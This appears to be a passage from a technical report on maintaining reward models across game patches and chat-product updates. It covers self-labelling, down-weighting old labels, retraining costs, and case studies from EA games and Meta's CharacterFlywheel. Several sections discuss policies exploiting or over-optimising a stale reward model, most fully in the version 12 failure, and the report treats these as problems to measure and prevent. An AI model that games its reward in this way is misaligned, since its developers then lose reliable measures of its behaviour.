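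SAVE raised average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 percent with the better of two policies. More training on existing preference labels gave 76.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then used the improved reward model to train a fresh policy, which is close to a relearning test. The new policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, was 54.2 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for a policy trained on the original reward model. Training with SAVE took 29 hours instead of 26.

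*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity. R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a labelled pair. It updates only a small attention module and the final scoring layer, so each update takes little compute. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels rose from 72.3 percent to 77.4 or 78.6 percent, depending on the policy. In a summarisation task, the policy's win rate rose from 75.3 to 81.6 percent.

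R2M is less suitable for a reward model that a developer wants to store and reuse, because the scores depend on the internal activity of a particular policy. When Huang and colleagues added this activity without training the reward model to use it, summarisation performance fell to about 51 percent. A new policy would probably require another round of adaptation.

Self-labelling can also reinforce the reward model's errors. If the model gives a courier who jumps into a pit a score 1 point higher than one who avoids it, it labels the jump as better. Training on that label widens the gap, perhaps to 3 points, which raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer from 73 to 95 percent without any new evidence.

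Experiments show this risk. When Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer with labels from the original scores, chat performance improved slightly, but the summarisation win rate fell from 75.3 to 66.9 percent. Wang and colleagues replaced SAVE's learned anchor with the average score of each group of responses, and benchmark accuracy fell to about 69 percent. Ackermann and colleagues tried another method that treats the most common kind of answer as the best one, and it did worse than ordinary training in three of four comparisons.

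A developer who uses self-labelling should therefore keep a set of fresh human labels out of training and return to the earlier version if accuracy on them falls. Self-labelling also can't reveal a change in what people want, because the labels come from the old preferences.

### Following preferences as they change

New human labels can conflict with old ones. Suppose 5,000 labels from last year favour a careful courier over one who explores, and 2,000 recent labels favour the explorer. A reward model trained with equal weight on each label would predict that people choose the explorer 29 percent of the time, so it would still rank the careful courier higher.

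One remedy is to give labels less weight as they age. If each label loses 10 percent of its weight every month, a twelve-month-old label has a weight of 0.28. The 5,000 old labels then count as about 1,400, and the predicted share for the explorer rises to 59 percent. *Controllable AI* (2026) summarises research that found a limit on the total loss from preference drift when labels are down-weighted exponentially in this way. Standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, got worse under drift.

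Age is a crude guide to which labels are outdated. A year-old label marking pits as bad is still correct, but weighting by age discounts it as much as an equally old label about exploring. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, makes a related distinction between forgetting and preference conflict. The update is meant to make the model forget that exploring is bad, but the model should still remember that pits are. If the studio knows what changed, it can remove only the labels about exploring and keep the rest at full weight.

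Another approach updates the estimate after every piece of feedback. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, apply it to summaries of product reviews. Their system is not a preference model trained on pairs. It keeps a profile of how much a user cares about each of ten aspects of a product, and multiplies each weight by

exp(η × (feedback − usual feedback) × the aspect's share of the summary)

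before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Here η controls the size of the step. Suppose a user's profile gives durability a weight of 0.8 and price 0.2. A summary entirely about price gets feedback 0.5 above usual, and η is 1. The weight on price then rises from 0.2 to 0.29.

Roy and colleagues simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. The learned profile followed after a delay. It recovered better when the system chose some of the review sentences at random than when it always chose those that best fitted the current profile. A system that shows only what the user used to like gets little feedback on anything else. The same problem can affect a reward model if people label only the behaviour it already scores highly, so a studio should also collect labels for some low-scoring behaviour.

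A reward model may also be able to adapt without any change to its parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model whose input includes examples of a person's choices and how long each choice took. The paper proves that response times can resolve ambiguities that the choices alone leave open. A studio would have to record those times from the start, because it can't recover them later.

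### New labels and full retraining

Fine-tuning continues training the stored model on new labels. It suits a model that is mostly right but doesn't cover something specific, such as mushrooms or a new tool. Mixing in old labels that are still valid reduces the risk that the model loses what it learned earlier.

Full retraining starts again from the underlying language model or an untrained network. It makes more sense than fine-tuning when many of the old labels are wrong, because fine-tuning starts from parameters that those labels shaped. It may also be necessary when the model needs a new kind of input. Retraining on the same labels and inputs is unlikely to help much.

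The choice of new pairs to label affects the cost. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison gives information about a score gap in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either choice. A pair that people split evenly on gives 0.25 units, and a pair with an 88 percent favourite gives 0.105. A label for the evenly split pair is therefore about 2.4 times as informative, at least for estimating that pair's own score gap.

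Active selection uses this idea to choose the most informative pairs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that adaptive selection works better than random pairs when labels are scarce. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports more accurate reward models and better choices among candidate responses than with earlier selection methods. These findings don't guarantee a smaller budget for a particular studio. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), for example, used a stand-in for human annotators and mainly measured reward-model accuracy, not the quality of the resulting policy.

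Active selection can also miss pairs that need new labels, because it relies on the model's own uncertainty and an outdated model can be confidently wrong about them. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that many selection methods use simplified approximations of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are. A studio could choose half of its new pairs actively and half at random, then compare how much each half improves accuracy on a separate test sample.

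The right repair depends on what the tests found.

| Finding | Cheapest repair likely to work |
|---|---|
| Rankings are right, but confidence is too high or too low | Temperature scaling |
| Rankings are wrong on the current policy's behaviour, but the old labels include similar behaviour | Reweighting old labels |
| New content or actions have no old labels | Fine-tuning on new labels |
| People now reverse many old choices | New labels, with the outdated ones removed or down-weighted |
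| The model's input can't represent the change | A new input and new labels, often with full retraining |

### What a renewal costs

The labels are only part of the cost of renewing a reward model. The amounts below are invented for illustration.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 5,000 new labels at a dollar each | $5,000 |
| Training the reward model | $300 |
| Testing it again | $1,200 |
| Retraining the policy | $2,500 |
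| Resetting thresholds and alarms | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,000 |

Retraining the policy can easily become the largest expense. For example, retraining OpenAI Five from scratch took two months. Without retraining, the policy keeps any bad habits it learned from the old reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined repeated rounds of retraining both the reward model and the policy in a simulated chat task. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, although the gains became smaller. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable, while policies trained from other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A developer who wants to save money by continuing from the latest policy should therefore first check that it hasn't learned to exploit the old reward model.

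A retrained reward model has a new scale and zero point, so thresholds set for the old model need to be checked. A rule such as "accept anything above 5" might accept 30 percent of responses under the old model and 60 percent under the new one. The developer can score the same stored responses with both models and find the new threshold that accepts 30 percent. People should still check a sample of responses near that threshold, since the old rule may have accepted too many or too few.

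### When renewal pays

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treats retraining as a decision under uncertainty. An ideal system would update its beliefs with every new observation, but a deployed model stays frozen between training runs. Katz calls the growing difference "learning debt" and recommends retraining when

P(shift) > (cost of retraining unnecessarily) / (cost of keeping an outdated model)

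Suppose renewing the reward model costs $10,000, and training a new courier on a stale one would waste $50,000. If the probability that the model is stale is p, keeping it has an expected cost of 50,000p dollars, so renewal is cheaper once p exceeds 20 percent. This assumes that renewal prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only 80 percent, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

The studio can estimate p from its own history. If 3 of the last 12 major patches made the reward model fail its tests, 25 percent is a reasonable initial estimate of p after the next one. Katz suggests assuming a higher probability around known events, such as product launches, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

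The costs are also estimates, so Katz recommends doubling and halving them to see whether the decision changes. In the example, doubling or halving either cost moves the threshold to 10 or 40 percent. A studio that puts p at 50 percent should renew in all of these cases. At 25 percent, the decision depends on the costs, so they are worth estimating more carefully.

Before paying $10,000, the studio can buy an audit for about $650, which covers 322 fresh pairs with two labels each. Suppose the audit catches a stale model 90 percent of the time and wrongly rejects a valid one 5 percent of the time. The studio renews the model only if it fails. If the model is stale, the expected cost after the audit is 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 50,000 = $14,000. If the model is valid, it is 0.05 × 10,000 = $500. The total expected cost is therefore

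650 + 14,000p + 500(1 − p) = 1,150 + 13,500p

At p = 20 percent, this comes to $3,850, compared with $10,000 for either renewing immediately or keeping the model. A failed audit would raise the probability that the model is stale to 82 percent, and a pass would lower it to about 3 percent.

The audit is the cheapest option when p is between about 3 and 66 percent. Below 3 percent, the studio should keep the model without an audit. Above 66 percent, it should renew the model immediately, because an audit would usually confirm that the model is stale and would occasionally miss the problem.

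These figures also leave out any losses while the studio waits for the results. That is reasonable if it can postpone training the new courier, but in a live product, a stale model may already be causing damage. Katz gives an example in which retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated forecast costs $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the problem would otherwise last more than two days. A week-long audit would be a poor choice in that case.

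An audit makes sense only if it is much cheaper than renewal. A comparison test usually is, but a relearning test may not be, because it requires training a new policy. As a cheaper check, Katz suggests training a small "shadow" model on recent data and comparing it with the deployed one. If the shadow model does clearly better, the deployed model is probably outdated. If both do badly, the labels or inputs may be faulty, and retraining on them would waste money.

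### Learned retraining schedules

A developer could train a system to decide when to retrain, instead of setting a threshold by hand. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested this on a model that predicts flight delays, not on a reward model. The data arrived in batches of 200 flights, and after each batch the system either updated the model or waited. It learned from a reward that increased when predictions improved and decreased with every update, by more if the update took longer to run.

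Valli V and Ji scored their predictions with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted delays that were real with the share of real delays the model caught.

| Schedule | Share of batches with an update | Total update time | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth batch | 9.9% | 2.29 s | 0.172 |
| After three batches above a drift threshold | 11.5% | 1.85 s | 0.155 |
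| Learned schedule | 1.6% | 0.27 s | 0.207 |

The learned schedule also had a higher F1 score than a fixed schedule with about the same number of updates, so its advantage didn't come only from updating less often.

These results are weak evidence because the underlying model was so poor. About 17.5 percent of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any schedule achieved. Balanced accuracy was 0.506 with the learned schedule and 0.509 with an update every tenth batch, while guessing gives 0.5.

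Two other findings are probably more useful. First, the learned schedule depended heavily on the measure of success. When Valli V and Ji rewarded improvements in accuracy instead of F1, the system made about 169 updates instead of 8, and its F1 score was lower. Second, the drift threshold they had tuned on flight data didn't work reliably on electricity data without retuning, so a studio shouldn't copy another product's threshold.

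Each update in this study took about 0.03 seconds, and the system had nearly 600 chances to make one. A studio that patches its game monthly makes twelve such decisions a year, each involving labels, tests and perhaps a new policy. Twelve decisions are too few to learn a schedule by trial and error, so a threshold based on estimated costs is a better starting point.

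## Practice in game development

Game studios have to decide whether to reuse a reward while the game is still changing, sometimes daily. Most published work on commercial games uses hand-weighted rewards, in which developers choose the terms and their weights. Learned reward models are rarer, and game updates cause different problems for them.

### A game that changes every day

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov et al., 2019) describes agents that the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) trained to test its games and play against people. Artists could change the look of a level overnight, even after an agent had learned it, so the researchers gave most agents a compact description of the game state from the game's own code instead of the picture on the screen. Similarly, repainting a level doesn't affect the scores of a reward model whose input is a character's coordinates, but it may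 change the scores of one that uses the picture.

*Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes modern games as live services that developers keep patching after release. For example, players may find a weakness in a computer-controlled goalkeeper and use it to score repeatedly. The studio then has to correct the goalkeeper quickly without spoiling the rest of its play.

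### Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space

*Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes adding trained agents to EA's automated tests. EA already used scripted bots, because testing an earlier Battlefield game by hand would have taken about 300 work-years. But in the shooter Battlefield 2042, the developers kept changing the helicopters' flight parameters, and nobody had time to rewrite the scripts after each change. In the horror game Dead Space (2023), the difficult part was moving in zero gravity.

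Both games used nearly the same hand-weighted reward:

r = α/d + βφ + γδ + ψ × (1 on reaching the waypoint, otherwise 0)

A waypoint is a point on the route the agent has to follow. Here d is the agent's distance from the straight line between waypoints, φ measures how directly it faces the next waypoint, and δ is how much closer it has come to that waypoint since the last step. The developers set the weights α, β, γ and ψ. They also penalised helicopters for flying sideways or upside down.

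No term depends on thrust or turning speed, so the reward describes the same goal after the flight parameters change. But the balance between the terms can shift, because the total progress reward for a route is the same at any speed, while the agent earns the reward for facing the waypoint at every step. Suppose one stretch earns 10 points for progress, plus 0.1 points per step for facing the waypoint. Ignoring the discount factor, a helicopter that covers it in 100 steps earns 10 points from each term. If an update halves its speed, it still earns 10 points for progress but 20 for facing the waypoint. Developers should therefore recheck any per-step reward when speeds change.

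Gillberg and colleagues advise studios to branch from the most stable version of the game and accept updates only once training works on that branch. They first built a simplified prototype in a different game engine, then a bare test range in the real one. The prototype's flight parameters didn't match the real game's, but its setup, including the reward, needed very little tuning in the test ranges for both games. This suggests that a hand-weighted reward can carry over even when the policy has to be retrained. Gillberg and colleagues still think a changing game will almost certainly require retraining at some point, possibly with new reward weights.

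Gillberg and colleagues also briefly tried a learned reward in Battlefield 2042, using the adversarial imitation method GAIL. People found the unfinished helicopters too hard to control, so good demonstrations were difficult to record. They add that any change to the game would make existing recordings obsolete. This is a serious problem for GAIL, which compares the agent's states and actions directly with the recorded ones. If an update doubles a helicopter's thrust, copying the old throttle positions sends it somewhere else. A method that uses the old dynamics to infer the pilot's goal could in principle still learn from the recordings, but the studio would need to keep the old build running.

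### Overnight retraining

Work on EA's football game EA SPORTS FC 25 shows how much faster retraining can become. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide where the goalkeeper should stand. With help from a professional goalkeeper, they hand-wrote a reward function that encourages saves and staying near the line between the ball and the centre of the goal, and penalises jerky movement. Early agents could outperform the game's built-in goalkeeper but moved unnaturally, partly because they never got tired.

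Training the goalkeeper with a standard algorithm initially took two to four days. In 2026, Sestini and colleagues reported cutting this from four days to about 12 hours, so a developer can train a new agent overnight. The 2025 paper gives 18 to 24 hours. The faster method starts with recorded play from the built-in goalkeeper, trains on short situations instead of whole matches, and periodically resets the networks and retrains them on stored play.

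Correcting a specific weakness takes 2 to 4 hours. A new network plays through only the situation that went wrong, but half of its training data comes from earlier play so that it keeps its other skills. The 2025 study made three such corrections in a row and measured success after each.

| Situation | Before | After correction 1 | After correction 2 | After correction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training scenarios | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
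| Weakness 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Weakness 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Weakness 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Each correction helped with its target, but the agent also forgot some of what it had learned. The first correction removed almost all of its limited skill in the second situation, and the third lowered its performance there by 11 percentage points. The researchers accept these losses because average performance rose, but they warn that repeated fine-tuning increases the risk of forgetting.

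These experiments added new situations but didn't change the rules of the game. If a patch changed how the ball bounces, the goalkeeper would still learn the old bounce from stored play, which makes up half of its training data.

The studio also keeps a suite of 344 tests that don't use the reward. One checks whether the goalkeeper moves towards the right post when a striker threatens it. Whenever people find a new problem, they add a test for it, and they run the suite on every retrained agent. The trained goalkeeper passed 91.5 percent of the tests and the built-in one passed 94 percent, but the original tests were written for the built-in version. A studio with a learned reward could use a suite like this as the independent measure in a relearning test.

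EA used a simpler hand-written reward to train soldiers' movement in the shooter Battlefield 6. The soldiers gain reward for getting closer to a target and lose it for collisions. Training takes about two hours because up to 240 agents can practise at once.

### How fast retraining affects reuse

When a studio can retrain a policy overnight, the old policy becomes less valuable and a reward that still works becomes more valuable, because every retraining run requires a reward. If training instead takes four days and the game changes daily, the new policy is already several builds out of date when training ends.

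Relearning tests also become cheap enough to run on every major build. The studio can train a new policy with the stored reward overnight and check it in the morning, before paying for any labels. If the policy is bad, the studio loses only a night of computing, so under the earlier cost threshold it needs stronger evidence to justify renewing the reward in advance. This holds only if the studio can detect a bad policy in testing before players encounter it.

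When policies train overnight, a developer can change a weight in a hand-written reward and see the result the next morning. Collecting 5,000 new comparisons for a preference model would still take about two weeks at the labelling rate in the Skywork project. Labelling is then the main delay, so a studio has more reason to keep the labels that are still valid.

### One reward through two real updates

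*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks when its world is patched* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through real updates to the card game Slay the Spire 2 while the reward stayed the same. The hand-written reward was based on how far the agent got in a game and whether it won. Neither measure depends on what any particular card does, so only the policies needed retraining.

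The first update changed 57 cards, 69 relics (items that help the player) and 35 monsters. Win rates fell by up to 10 percentage points. The researchers then reverted the changes one at a time and found that a single card explained almost all of the loss for the worst-affected character. Further training restored the old win rate in three to five hours. The second update rebalanced 40 cards, mostly for one character, whose win rate fell from 55 to 21 percent. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 lost points.

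The reward was still correct after both updates, so slow recovery alone doesn't show that a reward is outdated. The policy may just have a lot to relearn.

A policy can also fail to respond when a change makes an option better. After the first update, the agent stopped taking the weakened card. Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule, but the agent declined it all 156 times the game offered it. With more training, the agent's tendency to take the card returned to about half its former level after 400 to 500 million decisions, although it had fallen by half in only about 35 million.

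Testing a reward model by continuing to train an old policy could mislead a studio. Suppose mushrooms used to be poisonous, and an update makes them harmless. A courier that has learned to avoid mushrooms will rarely touch one, so the studio learns little from its behaviour about whether the reward model scores them correctly. A courier trained from scratch is a better test. The studio can also force the courier to pick up mushrooms in some of its practice games. In Slay the Spire 2, a similar intervention taught an agent to choose a group of related cards that it had previously ignored.

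### Letting a language model retune the weights

When a game update upsets the balance of a hand-weighted reward, someone has to find new weights. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do this for a racing game. The reward had four hand-written terms: speed, leaving the road, position across the road, and following the track. OpenAI's o3 chose the initial weights from a description of the goal, then proposed new ones after each round of training, using statistics such as the success rate and average speed. A human expert did the same task with the same information.

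| Round | Success with the language model's weights | Success with the expert's weights | Expert's weight for leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12.4% | 0.0% | −1 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | −1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | −10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | −20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | −50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | −100 |

The language model improved much faster at first, but the expert found the best weights. The expert's last result matters less than it seems, because a studio could keep the weights from round 4.

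The fall to 26 percent shows how fragile a reward can be. The expert only doubled the penalty for leaving the road, yet 52 percent of the attempts then ran out of time, probably because the agents became too cautious to drive properly. Results also varied widely between the five random seeds, each of which had 50 attempts. The reported mean and standard deviation are possible only if one seed succeeded in all 50, another in 15, and the other three in none. A studio that tested only one seed could have concluded that the new weights always worked or that they never did.

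The game didn't change during this experiment, so the experiment tested how well a language model can tune reward weights, not whether a reward still works after an update. Afonso and colleagues suggest using the method to retune rewards automatically when a game changes. That seems plausible, but the language model can adjust only the weights of existing terms. If an update adds oil slicks and no term covers them, someone has to write a new one.

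### Automated reward design for Gran Turismo

Language models can also write the reward terms themselves. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They compared their results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent trained with a reward function that experts had refined over time. That function has hand-designed terms for progress, overtaking, collisions, leaving the track and steering.

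In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions as code, and the researchers trained agents on five of them. A second AI model compared the agents' driving in pairs and picked the best agent. A person then described what was wrong with the winner, and the language model used this feedback in the next round. The second model's comparisons helped choose between rewards, but each agent still trained on a weighted sum of terms written by the language model, not on a learned reward model.

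The researchers ran the whole process ten times. All ten final agents kept collisions and time off the track within the limits set from GT Sophy's driving, and three had better average finishing positions than GT Sophy. Only three of ten agents trained without human feedback stayed within the limits. The model that made the comparisons agreed with people's preferences 74 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 79 percent.

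The process is too slow for daily builds. GT Sophy's full training takes about ten days, and each agent in the search trained for a fifth of that time, or about two days. Even with five agents training at once, four rounds of search would take about eight days, and the final agent would take another ten. All the tests used one car on one track, and none included an update to the game.

The most useful idea for reuse is to check a new reward against stored preferences before training anything. Ma and colleagues count how often the reward agrees with earlier choices between two pieces of driving, then convert the count to a score from −1 to 1. A reward that agrees with 80 of 100 choices scores (2 × 80 − 100) / 100 = 0.6. The score needed about 100 stored choices to predict clearly better than chance which agents the AI would prefer. The main experiments collected at most 40 per run, so the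 check probably contributed little to their results. A studio that already has a few hundred comparisons could run the check on every change to its reward weights with almost no extra work.

Passing this kind of check doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers adjusted the weights of two rewards that had trained poor agents until their scores almost perfectly matched a good reward's. One of the retrained agents finished in better positions but had more collisions, so its reward still needed a relearning test.

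### Reward models learned from comparisons

Researchers at Microsoft trained a preference model for Bleeding Edge, a team combat game released in 2020 (Jelley, Cao et al., 2024, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*). They wanted an agent to cross an island and use one particular launch pad out of three. They first trained it to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, then 300 successful examples. The resulting agent reached a launch pad 89 percent of the time, but it used all three pads instead of only the intended one.

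A program compared the agent's playthroughs and preferred those that reached the chosen pad and, among these, the faster ones. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Its only input was the picture on the screen, which it processed using part of the trained agent's network. After training on about 100 comparisons, which the researchers estimate a person could label in less than an hour, the model correctly ranked over 90 percent of pairs of unseen playthroughs.

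This is very little data, but the task was very simple. The researchers compared every pair within a set of playthroughs, so about 15 playthroughs are enough for 100 comparisons. All of them showed the same character on the same map, and the program never made mistakes. A designer judging whether a courier plays "carefully" would have to provide more labels and would sometimes contradict earlier choices.

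Training on the reward model's scores taught the agent to use the left pad consistently, but after a day of training it reached the right pad only about 40 percent of the time. The cause was the agent's starting behaviour. Only 1 percent of the earlier playthroughs that reached the right pad began on the right side of the island, so an agent starting there rarely earned the reward. Having the agent imitate the highest-scoring playthroughs before further training solved the problem. A studio that saw only the 40 percent success rate might have blamed the reward model and collected labels it didn't need.

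Jelley and colleagues didn't test the reward model on a later build of the game. Because it scores pictures, new art could change its scores even if the launch pads didn't move. It also depends on the trained agent's network, so a studio would have to store that exact version of the network with the reward model.

Google DeepMind also had people rate whether a game agent had completed a task and compare pairs of playthroughs, partly to calibrate reward models, according to *SIMA 2* (2025). For many tasks in commercial games, a program instead checks for particular text on the screen. These checks take few resources but can fail after a trivial update. If the developers change "Wood collected" to "Wood added", a check for the old words will count every success as a failure.

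In 2026, Sestini and colleagues at EA wrote that nobody had yet established whether designers should guide agents through demonstrations, preference comparisons or detailed rewards. They also noted that inverse reinforcement learning can work with little data but is often unstable. The earlier DE-AIRL experiments used a game built for research, and OpenAI Five's surgery transferred a policy trained on a hand-written reward. Most evidence about learned rewards in commercial games therefore comes from fixed builds, and the studies that followed real updates used hand-written rewards.

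### A procedure for a new build

When a new build arrives, the studio should first make a copy of it that won't change during testing. It should also keep the previous build, the recorded playthroughs, the stored comparisons, and every network the reward model uses.

A studio can use the patch notes to help decide what to test. Before the second update to Slay the Spire 2, Wang and colleagues used the notes to predict correctly that one character would get much weaker and the other five would hardly change. To decide what to test in a reward model, the studio can sort the changes by what they affect.

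| Change | Keep | Retest | Relabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| New art, same rules | The reward and all labels | Scores for the same playthrough shown with old and new art, if the input is pictures | Nothing, unless the art affects what people prefer |
| Different speeds or physics | Reward terms and labels about results | The balance of payments per step, and a newly trained policy | Clips that people would judge differently at the new speed |
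| A new item or ability | Rewards for familiar results | Fresh comparisons that include it | New clips that show it in use |
| Rebalanced items | Rewards for winning or reaching the exit | A policy that has to try the changed items | Comparisons that depended on the items' old strength |
| A new design goal | Labels that have nothing to do with the goal | Tests written for the old goal | Comparisons that the new goal could reverse |

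The quickest checks take minutes or hours. The studio can run its test suite on the current policy, rescore stored playthroughs and check any new reward weights against old comparisons. These checks can find broken inputs and accidental changes, but new content still needs a small set of fresh comparisons.

If the results look good, the studio can run a relearning test overnight, using the test suite as the independent measure and a policy trained on a simple hand-written reward as a control. If only the policies trained on the stored reward fail, the studio can revert half of the changes and train again. If the problem disappears, at least one of the reverted changes was responsible. Repeating this with smaller groups can find a single cause among 78 changes in at most seven nights. If the problem only shrinks a little each time, many changes probably contribute to it, and the studio should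 collect labels across all of them.

When a change to the game makes a learned reward model fail, the studio can limit relabelling to the comparisons affected by that change. Suppose faster guards make a courier character's old habits dangerous, and 400 of the 5,000 stored comparisons involve guards. The studio can tell people about the new speed and ask them to judge 50 of those 400 pairs again. If they reverse no more choices than usual, the old labels can stay. If they reverse many, the studio should remove or relabel all 400 and record new clips with the faster guards, but it can keep the other 4,600. The studio should also make the failure a permanent test for later builds.

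## Practice in deployed preference models

Chat products change from month to month too, and their developers rely on learned reward models more than game studios do. They keep these models valid mainly by retraining them regularly. The *CharacterFlywheel* report on Meta's AI characters describes this in unusual detail, including how old reward models performed on new data and how one version failed.

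### One cycle at Meta

Each cycle starts from users' conversations with the current version. Nie and colleagues filter them for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates and rebalance the rest. At least 10 percent of the sample must be opening turns, and no character can account for more than 3 percent. Without this cap, a reward model might mostly learn what suits a few popular characters.

Annotators then choose the more engaging of two responses. In static comparisons, they read an existing conversation and judge two possible final responses. In interactive ones, they chat with the character and choose after each turn. The developers filter out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so the preference model doesn't learn to rely on these features.

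The developers add the new labels to the old ones and train two preference models on the combined set. The first scores each response separately and guides the policy's training. The second compares two responses and picks the better one, as a second check during evaluation. The developers first train the new policy to imitate high-scoring responses, then adjust it slightly using preference data, and finally train it by reinforcement learning on the first model's scores.

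The cycle ends with an A/B test, in which 10 percent of users typically get the new version for a week and another 10 percent keep the old one. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which users engage with the characters. Engagement depth is the amount of engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. Depth alone can mislead because it rises if casual users leave.

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions after the public launch improved both measures. Their detailed results show this for only six, since version 8 had slightly lower breadth and version 12 had lower depth. Version 8's drop was well within the margin of error.

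### Outdated within a month

The table shows how often the first preference model agreed with annotators. Each row is a model trained on all labels up to and including that month's batch, and each column is a batch of comparisons from 2024. The main figures are for static comparisons, and those in brackets are for interactive ones.

| Newest training batch | September | October | November | December |
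|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% (60.8%) | 57.2% (50.3%) | 55.8% (50.0%) | 57.5% (51.3%) |
| October | 71.5% (63.4%) | 72.1% (64.4%) | 55.7% (51.0%) | 55.5% (52.1%) |
| November | 73.2% (64.5%) | 74.3% (62.4%) | 72.5% (62.8%) | 61.9% (54.6%) |
| December | 74.2% (64.4%) | 73.5% (63.1%) | 75.4% (64.8%) | 74.2% (66.9%) |

The September model was about 15 points less accurate on static comparisons from a batch dated only 25 days later. On interactive chats, it did no better than guessing. The drop on static comparisons is large enough to detect with about 80 fresh pairs, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

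Accuracy then stayed about the same on the next two batches. A slow change in people's tastes would probably have lowered accuracy gradually, so the sudden drop suggests that each batch has its own peculiarities.

Retraining restored the lost accuracy every time without reducing accuracy on the older batches. The December model did slightly better on September's static comparisons than the September model had. This is a good reason to keep old labels in the training data.

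The table can't show why accuracy fell, because several things changed at once. Between the September and October batches, Meta released a new version of the language model and let characters send pictures without being asked. The questions for annotators also changed during the project as new features and problems appeared.

There is some evidence that preferences did not reverse. The December model agrees with 73.5 to 75.4 percent of the static labels in each of the four batches, which would be hard to achieve if people had started to reject what they used to choose. But the model might distinguish the batches by style and score each according to different preferences.

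Having the same annotators label response pairs from the September and October policies, using the same prompts, could separate these causes. If the September reward model did badly only on the October policy's responses, the change in policy would be the likely cause.

### How to read the accuracies

To measure how much noisy labels affect such figures, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user conversations. They trained reward models on different selections of these labels, then tested them against one random label per pair and against unanimous labels only. The table gives the results for the models that score each response separately.

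| Labels used for training | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None from this sample | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous labels only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including contradictory ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training produced almost no gain when measured against single labels, but a gain of about 4 points when measured against unanimous labels. Contradictory labels were nearly as useful for training as unanimous ones. A developer with a small budget should therefore pay for repeated judgements mainly in the test set.

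Annotators' mistakes alone could produce the difference between the two columns. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response 75 percent of the time, and a reward model does so 68 percent of the time. The model agrees with a single label 0.68 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 59 percent of the time. Unanimous labels are right about 96 percent of the time, so the model agrees with them about 67 percent of the time. These figures match the first row, although the calculation ignores that unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge.

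If the October labels were equally noisy, an accuracy of 57.2 percent would mean that the September model still picked the better response 64 percent of the time. The interactive result of 50.3 percent would correspond to only about 51 percent, so correcting for noise barely improves it.

Noise also can't explain the fall. The October model reached 72.1 percent on the October batch, so those labels were predictable for a model trained on similar ones.

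### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, Nie and colleagues calculate its win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores its response above the previous version's. This measure tends to overstate how often people prefer the new version. Before the public launch, new versions had win rates of 53.6 to 57.6 percent, but people preferred them only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time. Noise in people's choices may account for part of the difference.

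Version 12, released in November 2024, had a win rate of 70.7 percent on prompts from user traffic, the highest of any version. On internal traffic, which comes from testers and contractors, its win rate was only 43.7 percent. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval −5.6 to −0.2), and breadth hardly changed (+0.05 percent).

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The preference model that takes both responses as input didn't reveal the problem, since it also preferred version 12 on 66.8 percent of user prompts. It was a poor independent check because it was trained on the same preference data.

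After this failure, the developers decided to keep win rates below 65 percent, and ideally around 60. The table compares the versions around version 12.

| Version | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
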